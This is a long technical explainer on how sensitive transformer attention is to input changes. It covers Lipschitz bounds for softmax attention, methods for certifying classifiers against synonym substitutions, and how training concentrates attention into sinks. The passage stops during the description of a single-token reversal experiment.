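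A case with three tokens shows why. Let each token be a single number, and let its query, key and value all equal that number. The tokens are x, R and −R, and we follow the output at the first one. Its scores are x², Rx and −Rx. At x = 0 all three scores are 0, so each weight is 1/3 and the output is 0. If x increases to a tiny number δ, the score δ² is negligible, and the weights become approximately 1/3, (1 + Rδ)/3 and (1 − Rδ)/3. The output is then

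δ/3 + R(1 + Rδ)/3 − R(1 − Rδ)/3 = (2R²/3 + 1/3)δ

The derivative is therefore 2R²/3 + 1/3, which is 1 at R = 1, 67 at R = 10 and 6,667 at R = 100. The 1/3 comes from the content path, because the first token's attention weight on itself is 1/3. The rest comes from the weight path and grows with the square of R, because R both multiplies δ in the scores and sets the distance between the values that gain weight and those that lose it.

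Kim and colleagues' general proof has the same structure. The derivative at a token includes the attention-weighted variance of all the tokens. When the token is the zero vector, it attends equally to every token, however far apart the others are, so the variance can be arbitrarily large. The result holds for every ℓp norm and any number of heads, as long as the learned matrices are not zero. It still holds when the queries and keys have bias terms.

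The output is this steep only over a short distance. With R = 10, moving x from 0 to 0.1 raises the output to 5.8, a little less than the 6.7 that the derivative predicts. Moving x to 1 raises the output to 9.999, whereas the derivative predicts 67. The output is an average of the three tokens, so it can never exceed 10. The derivative therefore greatly overestimates the effect of a large change here, whereas in the previous section it was tiny even though a word swap had a large effect. When one word is swapped for another, the spread of the value vectors gives a more reliable limit on the change in output than the derivative at the starting point.

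The inputs of a real model also cannot grow without limit, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length allow only finitely many inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) concludes from this that the lack of a global constant is not a significant limitation in practice. A constant does exist for this finite set of inputs, but it may be too large to be useful.

Layer normalization imposes a more specific limit. The original transformer normalizes after each attention step and most newer models normalize before it, but both designs restrict the size of the vectors that enter attention, as Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?*. RMSNorm, a common variant, rescales each vector of d numbers to length √d and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. For the 768 numbers per token in BERT's standard version, √d is about 27.7.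 Normalization also keeps a token's vector from shrinking to zero, as the first token's did in the example. The token's query can still be zero, because the query matrix maps the vector to one with far fewer numbers and so sends some nonzero vectors to zero.

Normalization can itself amplify changes, though. It divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so normalization's derivative grows without limit as that deviation approaches zero. The systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists this among the obstacles to building a transformer with a known Lipschitz constant.

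### Bounds for inputs of limited size

Once the token vectors have a maximum length R, a finite bound is possible. The usual measure treats a whole text as one long vector, so that the size of a change combines the changes at all n positions by Euclidean length. Let ‖V‖ be the spectral norm of the value matrix, and let A be the product of the query and key matrices, including the division by √d. Castin and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

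√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)^½

For a fixed R, this grows in proportion to √n. If a text becomes four times as long, the bound doubles.

This growth can occur even when softmax is not sensitive at all. Suppose every position gives all its attention to the same token. If that token's value moves by ε, each of the n outputs moves by ε through the content path alone, and the Euclidean length of the combined change is √n × ε. Castin and colleagues proved that as all the tokens are multiplied by an ever larger factor, attention becomes one-hot for almost every arrangement of tokens. The weight path then vanishes exponentially fast, and the local constant approaches a value no greater than ‖V‖√n. The exceptions include inputs with a token whose query is zero, as in the worked case. Castin and colleagues call this limit oversimplified, since rows of attention weights in real models usually have more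 than one sizeable entry.

They also proved that the rate of √n can't be improved for texts of realistic length. With the value matrix set to the identity, some inputs have a constant of at least √(n − 1)/2, provided that

n ≤ 1 + exp(2R²γ)

where γ is a number computed from the eigenvalues of A. In trained BERT and GPT-2 models reading real text, R²γ was between about 100 and 1,000. Even the lower figure allows n to exceed 10⁸⁶, so the condition never fails in practice.

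For texts longer than that, a different bound takes over. It treats a text as a distribution of tokens instead of a list, and it doesn't depend on n:

‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²)

When ‖V‖ and ‖A‖R² are both 1, this bound is about 30, which is smaller than the other bound for any text of more than 58 tokens. But it grows exponentially with ‖A‖R², and at the values found in trained models it is too large to be useful. The inputs that come close to such extreme constants are unusual, with one token separated from a cluster of all the others.

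Neither formula takes account of where the attention actually goes. Yudin and colleagues bound the local constant at a particular input, using its table of attention weights P and the matrix X of its token vectors:

‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ × maxᵢ ‖Jᵢ‖)

Here Jᵢ is the softmax Jacobian for row i, and g₁ from the previous section is a close upper bound on its norm. The first term in the bracket covers the content path, and the second covers the weight path. The 2 is there because an edit can change both keys and queries. The learned matrices enter through ‖V‖ and ‖A‖, the size of the input through ‖X‖, and the distribution of attention through ‖P‖ and the Jacobians.

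If every row of P is one-hot, the Jacobians are zero and only ‖V‖‖P‖ remains. ‖P‖ is 1 if each position attends to a different token and √n if they all attend to the same one, which agrees with the copying argument above. Concentrated attention therefore removes one source of sensitivity, but it strengthens another if all positions attend to the same token. Yudin and colleagues offer the first effect as only a partial explanation of attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a great deal of attention.

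The weight term is pessimistic because it takes the maximum over rows. A single position that divides its attention evenly between two tokens raises the maximum of ‖Jᵢ‖ to its limit of 1/2, even if every other position attends to only one token. Nair found that rows almost this sensitive occur in language models.

The bound also grows faster with length than Castin and colleagues' bound. It can grow linearly in n, because ‖X‖² can be as large as nR². Yudin and colleagues rearranged the proof to recover a rate of √n with a better constant, about 2 instead of 3.5 when ‖A‖R² is large, but this version no longer depends on the attention weights. On the vision transformers they tested, the version that does depend on the attention weights was tighter than earlier bounds, despite growing faster with n.

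For the three tokens 0, 10 and −10, with all the learned matrices equal to 1, the true local constant is 67.

| Bound | Growth with text length n | Uses the attention weights | Value for tokens 0, 10, −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, general | √n | No | 625 |
| Castin and colleagues, very long texts | None | No | about 10⁸⁹ |
| Yudin and colleagues | Up to n | Yes | 134 |

Yudin and colleagues' bound is twice the true value because it counts the full effect of changes through both keys and queries, and only the query matters here. The other two bounds must hold for every input with tokens up to length 10, including inputs worse than this one.

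### The constant in trained models

Castin and colleagues measured the local constant of attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 on passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. For each even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they ran the model on ten passages and recorded the vectors entering the attention layer. For a 100-token passage, the layer's Jacobian is a 76,800 × 76,800 matrix. They computed its spectral norm without writing out the full matrix, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose until the vector settled on the most amplified direction.

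On real text the constant grew roughly as n^¼, so making a passage 16 times as long would double it, compared with a fourfold increase at the worst-case rate of √n. This pattern held across different layers and both sets of texts, with or without masking of later tokens. The exception was the trained GPT-2, whose constant could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had larger token vectors after normalization. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that R stays fixed as n grows.

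They then built inputs designed to be sensitive. They placed one vector at a distance R from zero along an eigenvector of A and made all the other vectors identical, either halfway to the first or directly opposite it. For the two BERT models, they chose R to match the average size of real token vectors, 15.5 and 21.5. On these inputs the constant did grow as √n, but they don't resemble sentences, and real text may never produce them. Length alone also doesn't make an input sensitive. When the value matrix is the identity, an input of one vector repeated n times has a constant of exactly 1 for every n.

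The measurements on real passages use typical text, but they still describe the most damaging direction of change at each passage, because that is what the spectral norm measures. The theoretical bounds take the worst case over passages as well as directions.

Little of the looseness in these bounds comes from softmax. Across the heads and layers of a large vision transformer, Yudin and colleagues found that g₁ overestimated the norm of the softmax Jacobian by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for a simpler formula from Nair. Much more of the looseness comes from multiplying separate maxima. The product ‖X‖²‖A‖ × maxᵢ ‖Jᵢ‖ can match the real amplification only if the query-key matrix stretches most along the direction in which the tokens vary most, and this coincides with the position where the attention weights are most sensitive to changes in the scores.

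### From one layer to a whole network

The same problem occurs on a larger scale between layers. If one layer can amplify a change by at most K₁ and the next by at most K₂, together they can amplify it by at most K₁K₂. If a step has a bound of K before its result is added to its input, as happens in attention, the bound after the addition is 1 + K. Suppose a network has 12 layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step, and K = 10 for every step. The bound is then 11²⁴, or about 10²⁵.

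The product equals the true constant only if each layer's most amplified output direction is also the next layer's most amplified input direction. Luo and colleagues describe an estimate of the gap by Virmaux and Scaman for simpler feed-forward networks. If the directions in successive layers were random and independent, the true constant would be smaller than the product by a factor of about π at each junction between layers. Over 24 layers, the product would be too large by a factor of more than 10¹¹. Trained layers aren't independent, so the estimate is only a guide. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, and the methods that do so work only for small networks.

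In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) calculated such products for working language models. They trained transformers with 145 million parameters, limiting the norms of the weight matrices and replacing or removing components with no finite Lipschitz constant. A model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of the same size. They matched the ordinary model's accuracy only by letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

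The model's behaviour was nowhere near that extreme. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Activation size doesn't measure sensitivity, but Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as a sign that the network operates far from the worst case. The model with the low bound lost accuracy because a very loose upper bound had to be kept small, so the loss doesn't show that accurate language modelling requires great sensitivity.

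### Why a large constant does not make a model vulnerable

A small Lipschitz constant can prove that a small change to the input won't alter a prediction, but a large one is inconclusive. If it is an upper bound, the true constant may be far smaller. Even an exact constant shows only that some input and some direction of change produce that amplification.

How much the layer amplifies a small change depends heavily on the direction of the change. At the tokens 0, 10 and −10, a tiny change to the first token moves the layer's output by 67 times as much, while an equally small change to either of the others moves it by only about 1.05 times as much. Real layers have far more input directions. Suppose a layer has 76,800, as for a 100-token passage in BERT, and it amplifies changes along one of them 67 times and leaves changes along the rest at their original size. A random small change would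 grow by about 3% on average, but an attacker who could change the input along the one amplified direction would get the full factor of 67. The layer's Lipschitz constant measures only this worst case.

An attacker who edits text can't move the input in any direction they like, since a synonym attack offers at most a few dozen replacements for each word. Training determines whether any of these replacements moves the input in a direction that the layer strongly amplifies, and the bounds don't take training into account.

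The prediction also has to cross a margin. If a classifier's highest logit leads the runner-up by m, and the network from input to logits has a Lipschitz constant K, then no change shorter than

m / (√2 K)

can alter the predicted label. Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. The √2 allows for the leading logit to fall while the runner-up rises. A classifier with K = 10 and a margin of 20 is safe against any change shorter than 1.41. One with K = 1 and a margin of 0.5 is safe only up to 0.35, although it is ten times less sensitive. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes K a hundred times larger, but it does the same to the margin, so the safe distance stays the same. A Lipschitz constant quoted without a margin therefore isn't a measure of robustness.

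With a bound of 10²⁶⁴ in place of K, a margin of 10 guarantees an unchanged prediction only up to a distance of about 7 × 10⁻²⁶⁴. No two different words have embeddings that close, so the guarantee covers no edits. Beyond that distance, the rule can't determine whether the prediction changes. Proving that a prediction stays the same under actual word swaps requires much tighter bounds.

There is some evidence that lowering the constant helps. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers, both about 45% accurate on unaltered pictures, whose constants were bounded by 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as they strengthened an attack on the pixels, but the two were also trained with different algorithms, so the constant may not explain the difference. When Yudin and colleagues penalized the softmax term during training, an image classifier's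 accuracy under a strong attack rose from 2.1% to only 4.2% at best, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell by about two percentage points.

Both experiments concern images. For text, where the usual definition of a Lipschitz constant doesn't directly apply, Luo and colleagues suggest measuring input changes by Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. By this measure, "film" is one edit from "films" and five from "movie". It suits typos, but it puts "film" one edit from "firm", so it can't replace a judgement about meaning. The review lists extending guarantees to other distances and to networks as large as transformers among the field's unsolved problems.

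## Proving that no permitted word substitution changes a prediction

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model gives the same label to every text in a defined set, such as all versions of a review made by replacing some words with listed synonyms. A failed attack doesn't prove this. For example, the attack TextFooler often failed against an overconfident classifier that Raina and colleagues built, but a better search found damaging swaps for most of the reviews.

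If an attacker may change only one word, certification is simple because we can run the model on every altered version. A 20-word review with 50 candidate substitutions per word has only 1,000 of them. If every word may change at once, there are 51²⁰ versions, or about 10³⁴, so we have to enclose them all in one region and bound the network's output over that region. The Lipschitz bounds in the previous section are far too loose for this, so certification methods track the region around one text through the layers of one trained network.

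### Linear bounds from embeddings to logits

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method of this kind for transformers. It lets the embedding of a chosen word move anywhere within a ball of radius ε around its original position, while the other words stay fixed. For each number the network computes, the method keeps a lower and an upper bound, both linear functions of the changed embedding.

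1. Start from the word's original embedding x₀ and a radius ε.
2. Carry the bounds through each multiplication by a learned matrix. Where a weight is negative, the lower and upper bounds swap roles.
3. Enclose each curved function between two straight lines over the range its input can take. For the exponential, the upper line joins the endpoints of the curve and the lower line is a tangent.
4. In attention, enclose each product of two changing numbers between two flat planes. Such products occur when queries meet keys and again when attention weights multiply value vectors.
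5. Subtract the wrong label's logit from the correct label's. If the lower bound on this difference is a·x + b, its smallest value in a Euclidean ball is a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖. If that is positive, no point in the ball changes the label.

A binary search over ε then finds the certified radius, the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. A negative result in step 5 may be a false alarm, because the lines and planes also enclose outputs that the network never produces.

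### A weak proof or a weak model

Shi and colleagues tested small sentiment classifiers with one to three layers on Yelp reviews and on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary at each position and recorded the nearest one that flipped the label. The true radius can't exceed the distance to that word. They also ran interval bounds, a simpler method that keeps only a minimum and a maximum for each number. The table gives average Euclidean distances over ten sentences per model.

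| Reviews | Layers | Radius from interval bounds | Radius from linear bounds | Nearest word that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

For the same three-layer Yelp model, linear bounds certify a radius 100 million times larger than interval bounds do, so the interval radius is tiny because the proof is weak. Linear bounds have the same problem to a lesser degree. Going from one layer to three cut the radius they certify on Yelp by 85%, but the nearest word that flips the label stayed about as far away, and accuracy stayed at about 91.5%. Points between words might flip the label at a shorter distance, but they don't correspond to any text.

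A small certified radius is evidence of a weak model only if a counterexample is also nearby. The result for the one-layer SST model is the least ambiguous, because its certified radius is 69% of the distance to a word that flips the label.

Even loose radii can rank words by how much they matter to the prediction. In a one-layer model, Shi and colleagues picked out the word with the smallest radius relative to the length of its embedding. On Yelp, these were mostly words such as "terrible", "great" and "perfect", while the words with the largest radii were mostly full stops and "the".

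### Where the bounds lose precision

Let x be an entry of a query, between l_x and u_x, and y an entry of a key, between l_y and u_y. Shi and colleagues bound their product from below by the plane

l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

The product exceeds this plane by (x − l_x)(y − l_y). If both numbers range from −1 to 1, the error can reach 4, and doubling both ranges quadruples it. If either number is fixed, the error is zero. In the first layer, changing one word adds little error to the scores, because only that word's score with itself multiplies two changed vectors. After that layer, attention has spread the change to every position, so both factors vary in every product. Each score is a sum of many such products, 64 in the original transformer.

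Softmax causes a different problem, because each exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose one token's score s₁ can range from 0.5 to 1.5 and the other's, s₂, from −0.5 to 0.5. The first token's weight is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

The numerator lies between 1.65 and 4.48 and the denominator between 2.26 and 6.13. Dividing the extremes gives a range of 0.27 to 1.99, although no attention weight can exceed 1. The calculation has paired a large exp(s₁) above the line with a small exp(s₁) below it. Dividing top and bottom by exp(s₁) removes the duplicate:

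1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁))

The difference s₂ − s₁ lies between −2 and 0, so the weight lies between 0.50 and 0.88, which is the exact range for these scores.

If we enclose the exponential between two straight lines and then do the same for the reciprocal, using the standard formulas, the range widens again, to between 0.41 and 1.00. Even the exact range may be too wide for a real edit, because using a separate interval for each score leaves out any link between them. If a changed word always moves both scores by the same amount, for example, their difference stays at 1 and the weight stays at 0.73.

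### Tighter enclosures

A zonotope is a region that can preserve links between quantities, because it represents each one as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. If s₁ = 1 + 0.5e and s₂ = 0.5e, where e lies between −1 and 1, then s₁ − s₂ is exactly 1 because e cancels. In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) adapted zonotopes to attention and certified average radii 28 times larger than the best earlier method. They also certified predictions on long texts in which each word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

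Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) tightened the bounds on softmax itself in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. They enclosed the function between two curves and then replaced each curve with a single tangent plane, so they approximated once instead of at every step. On a classifier of handwritten digits with 98.2% accuracy, this raised the share of certified images from 30.0% to 71.6% when each pixel could change by about 2% of its range. On a film-review transformer with 74% accuracy, the share of certified reviews rose only from 45.0% to 47.2% when each entry of the embeddings could move by 0.1. The small gain suggests that most of the imprecision in the text model's bounds came from elsewhere, though the two networks also differed in design and training.

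Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue in *GaLileo* that earlier methods lose precision because they bound softmax's exponentials and reciprocals separately, which ignores how the inputs depend on one another. With joint bounds, they certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as those of Shi and colleagues in a similar running time.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, got a gain of similar size by bounding the dot products more tightly. They add a second plane that bounds each product from the opposite corner. When both factors range from −1 to 1, using the better plane at each point cuts the largest error from 4 to 1. But the combined bound has a crease where the two planes meet, and tracking every crease through the network would take exponential time. They instead use a weighted average of the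 two planes and adjust the weights to raise the final lower bound on the logit difference.

With one layer, their radii were close to those of Shi and colleagues. With six layers, they were up to 3.6 times as large, and with TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer version of BERT, up to about 2.7 times. The search is slow, raising the average time for the six-layer SST model from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. The models were about as accurate as those of Shi and colleagues, at 81% to 83% on SST and 91% to 92% on Yelp.

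Both the dot products and softmax therefore make the proofs much less precise. The two maximum gains come from different experiments, so they don't show which operation reduces precision more. They also don't show which part of the network an attacker exploits, because an operation can be hard to bound even if its output changes little when words are substituted in real sentences.

Deeper models remain harder to certify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether findings about a model at one input also hold for slightly different inputs. For changes of 0.005, carrying enclosures layer by layer through a four-layer synthetic transformer certified 12.5% of one type of query at the third layer and none at the fourth. Approximating the preceding layers in a single step restored the certificates, but this method estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled points. Those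 points could miss the worst case, so the result is weaker than a full proof.

Exact methods avoid false alarms. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) computes the smallest change that alters a prediction, for transformers that replace softmax with sparsemax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. Liu and colleagues note that this approach is harder to scale.

A tighter radius doesn't necessarily cover more words. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a ball around an embedding may contain few meaningful words. If the nearest synonym is 0.5 away, a certified radius of 0.1 covers no synonyms. One remedy is to enclose the permitted words in a box and certify the box.

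### Certificates for large language models

Methods that analyse attention are still far from handling large language models. Shi and colleagues considered even BERT too difficult in 2020, and the largest models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 had six layers or were compressed. However, certificates now cover more kinds of edits. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) certifies decoder-only transformers, the family that includes GPT, against edits that change a text's length. Word-substitution methods can't cover these edits, which include typos that split a word into more tokens.

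Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of size by treating the model as a black box. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote among the predictions. The certificate applies to the result of the vote, so it doesn't guarantee the prediction from a single run of the model. It also gives no information about attention.

The simplest version for text hides random words. Suppose a text has n words, of which s stay visible, and an attacker changes d of them. If all d changed words happen to be hidden, the model sees exactly the same input as before. A label's share of the vote can therefore change by at most the probability that at least one changed word stays visible:

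Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

Here C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The winning label is safe if its lead over every other label exceeds 2Δ. With ten words and three visible, Δ is 0.30 for one changed word and 0.53 for two. A vote of 90% to 10% has a lead of 0.8, which is enough for one changed word but not for two. In practice, the method also has to allow for sampling error.

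*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) applies this idea to GPT-3.5. A language model first cuts the text down to its most informative words. The method then generates 1,000 copies by replacing random words with synonyms instead of hiding them, and takes the vote over the largest group of copies with similar meanings. The average certified radius, at 95% confidence, was 1.58 words on SST, 3.51 on news articles and 1.16 on GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 for plain word hiding.

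These radii depend on an assumption about how reliably the replacements preserve meaning. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1 to represent this reliability, and their algorithm takes γ as an input. In the ten-word example, setting γ to 0.5 would raise the certified radius from one word to three without changing any votes. The original argument also requires that hidden words have no influence on the copy, but a dictionary synonym depends on the word it replaces, which the attacker may have changed. The radius also counts words in the shortened text, so it doesn't cover an edit that changes which words remain after shortening.

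The certificate also covers all replacements, not only synonyms. With a radius of one, changing "great" to "terrible" in a film review cannot change the label, and changing a number in a mathematics problem cannot change the answer. A model with a small radius may therefore be behaving correctly, especially on short texts where one word decides the answer.

Wang and colleagues also attacked Vicuna, an open model, with their method in place. On SST, TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word swaps, still succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% under plain hiding. DeepWordBug's misspellings succeeded 31.2% of the time, compared with 47.4% under plain hiding.

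## Why training concentrates attention on a few tokens

The effect of swapping a word depends partly on which tokens the model has learned to attend to. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, its output depends almost entirely on that token's value vector. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) argue that training pushes softmax attention towards this state even when attending to every token would solve the task just as well.

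### A model with only values and scores

Varre and colleagues reduce an attention head to

β = Vσ(a)

Here σ is softmax, a is a list of p attention scores, and the p columns of V are value vectors. The output β is the average of the columns, weighted by s = σ(a). Training adjusts V and a directly, whereas a transformer computes both from the text.

Many combinations of V and the weights a produce the same output. For example, if every column of V equals the desired output, any weights will produce it. The loss depends only on β, so any preference for concentrated weights must come from the training process.

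For a task with two labels, the loss is the logistic loss

L = log(1 + exp(−⟨β\*, β⟩))

where β\* is a fixed vector pointing towards the correct label and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. Let uᵢ be the dot product of token i's value vector with β\*. This is the token's usefulness, because it measures how strongly the token pushes towards the correct label. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

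duᵢ/dt = γ‖β\*‖² sᵢ

daᵢ/dt = γ sᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Here ū is the attention-weighted average usefulness, and γ = 1/(1 + exp(⟨β\*, β⟩)) shrinks as the model becomes more confident. The second equation follows from the softmax Jacobian. A token's score rises if the token is more useful than average and falls if it is less useful. Tokens with more weight also gain usefulness faster, by the first equation, so an early lead grows.

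Suppose three tokens start with equal weights and have usefulness 2, 1 and 0. The table shows them over two training steps, where β\* has length 1 and γ times the step size is 1.

| Step | Attention weights | Usefulness | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 | 2.33, 1.33, 0.33 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.57, 0.27, 0.16 | 2.78, 1.65, 0.56 | 2.13 |

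The second token's usefulness starts exactly at the average, so its score doesn't change in the first step. After that step, the average has risen to 1.55 but the token's usefulness is only 1.33, so it loses weight even though it points to the correct label and its usefulness is still growing.

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the same above-average rule for the scores of ordinary attention layers. Varre and colleagues attribute the runaway concentration to training the scores and the values together. They did not see it when they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each token's weight from its own score alone, so raising one token's weight does not lower the others.

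### When the weights become one-hot

The main theorem assumes that all scores start at zero and that no two tokens start out equally useful. Under the logistic loss, the tokens then keep their initial order of usefulness, the gaps between them widen, and the loss approaches zero. The weight of the token that started out most useful approaches 1, and all the other weights approach 0. If the starting values are random, which token ends up with nearly all the weight depends on chance.

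If token 0 is the winner and δ is the smallest initial gap in usefulness, then for every other token j

sⱼ/s₀ ≤ 1 / (1 + (δ/p) ∫γ dt)

The integral adds up the training signal over time. It grows without limit because the logistic loss never reaches zero, but it grows only as fast as log t. A sharper estimate bounds the losing weights by a constant divided by (log t)², so squaring the training time cuts that bound by a factor of four. Real training may therefore stop well before the weights are one-hot.

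The result for regression is weaker. If the loss is the squared distance between β and a target vector, the error shrinks exponentially and the integral stays finite. The weights concentrate but generally don't become one-hot. This result assumes that V starts at zero and that the initial weights differ. In simulations, regression problems that took longer to solve produced more concentrated weights.

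Both proofs also require the gradient of the loss with respect to β to point along β\* throughout training. Real training is unlikely to satisfy this, since texts with different labels can produce gradients in different directions for the same parameters. Gradient flow also leaves out random batches and adaptive step sizes. However, attention still concentrated in simulated regressions where the gradient was no longer aligned with β\*.

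Training can leave attention far from one-hot, even in a small model. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) trained one-layer models on sequences of informative and uninformative tokens. They fixed the share of attention on the informative tokens and measured how much a slightly larger share would reduce the loss. When the layer stored its value and output matrices separately, as transformers normally do, the benefit faded quickly once the share reached about 40%. By then these matrices had already brought the loss close to zero, so little error remained to sharpen the attention further.

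Merging those two matrices into one slowed their learning, and attention kept sharpening. Raising the learning rate of the query and key matrices had a similar effect. All of these models predicted well, so a model's accuracy doesn't indicate how concentrated its attention is.

### Attention sinks in language models

To see whether softmax also concentrates attention in large models, Varre and colleagues compared two language models with 7 billion parameters and matching hyperparameters and training compute. One used softmax attention and the other used sigmoid attention. On 1,000 text samples of up to 256 tokens, they measured the average share of each head's total attention weight that went to its top token. The softmax heads were significantly more concentrated, as the theory predicts. The researchers did not test how either model responded to changed words.

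In many language models, much of this concentrated attention goes to an attention sink, a token, usually the first, that receives attention without informing the answer. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink with ordinary text and 91% with random tokens, so the first token does not need to be meaningful to act as a sink.

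The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a common explanation, which is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Gu and colleagues tested this by training models with different attention functions. In models with 1 billion parameters, 45% of heads had a sink under softmax, but only 2.5% did under sigmoid attention. The sigmoid model's validation loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 instead of 3.07. In smaller models, forcing the sigmoid weights to add up to 1 raised the share of heads with sinks from 0.4% to 30%. The fixed total therefore seems to matter more than softmax's exponential.

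Softmax doesn't make sinks inevitable, though. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding a learned gate to the attention output removed them from models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. Sinks also depend on the task. Varre and colleagues trained two-layer models to complete a repeated pair of tokens, and almost no sinks formed under any attention function when the loss covered only the final prediction. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that some computations require sinks, however the model is trained.

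A sink can make a head highly concentrated without making it depend heavily on any meaningful word. Suppose a sink has 90% of the weight and a value vector of zero, while ten words have 1% each. If we replace one of those words and the weights stay the same, the output moves by only 1% of the change in that word's value vector. If a word held the 90% instead of the sink, the head would be just as concentrated, but replacing that word would move the output by 90% of the change in its value vector.

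Real sinks do have small value vectors, and the model does not appear to need their content. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. In the standard model, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. With the extra key, no heads had a sink on the first token, 73% had one on the extra key, and the model predicted text about as well as the standard one.

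This result fits only part of the value-softmax theory. In the theorem, the winning token's usefulness grows without limit, but the extra key contributed nothing. The above-average rule can still explain why the extra key gained weight, because a value of zero is better than average if the other tokens' value vectors would on average make the prediction worse.

Sinks may protect a model from small edits. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, changed single words in prompts to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best". These edits affected the vectors at other positions much more when the researchers removed the token that marks the start of the text, which normally acts as the sink. Removing that token also gives the model an unusual input, which could account for some of the difference.

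They also examined a head in Gemma's first layer that attends to the start token by default. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head instead attends sharply to the apostrophe, which has a large value vector. Most edits would leave such a head unchanged, but adding or deleting an apostrophe could switch it on or off. The head can therefore have low average sensitivity but high worst-case sensitivity.

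### Entropy collapse during training

The entropy of a row of attention weights is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. It is zero when one token has all the weight and log n when n tokens share it equally. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) reports that entropy collapse and unstable training tend to occur together.

*Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers* (Hong and Lee, 2025) traces the collapse to the spread of the attention scores. With random scores for 200 tokens, the entropy fell from 4.9, out of a possible 5.3, to 0.012 when the standard deviation of the scores rose from 1 to 8. Normalizing the queries and keys limited the spread and kept training stable. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) identifies poor initial parameter values as another cause.

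Hong and Lee link collapse to large gradients through a bound on the attention layer's derivative. One term in the bound is the square root of the sum of all squared attention weights, which rises from 1 for even attention to √n for one-hot attention. This term can overstate sensitivity to edits because it equals √n for every one-hot pattern, but the content path amplifies changes by that factor only if all positions attend to the same token.

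Ordinary training concentrates attention much less than a collapse does. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) tracked models with 774 million parameters through early training. The average top attention weight rose from 1% to 17%, but at least half of the sampled rows in each layer remained almost as sensitive to score changes as softmax allows. Rows became markedly less sensitive only when their attention was strongly concentrated. A moderate fall in entropy therefore does not show that a model has become less sensitive or that its output depends on a single word.

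### Reversing a prediction by changing one token

Varre and colleagues tested the danger of concentrated attention with a task in which every token revealed the label. They divided a vocabulary into four groups, one for each label, and built each input from about ten random tokens of one group. A classifier could solve the task by attending to any token or to all of them. A special CLS token at the end collected the information for the prediction.

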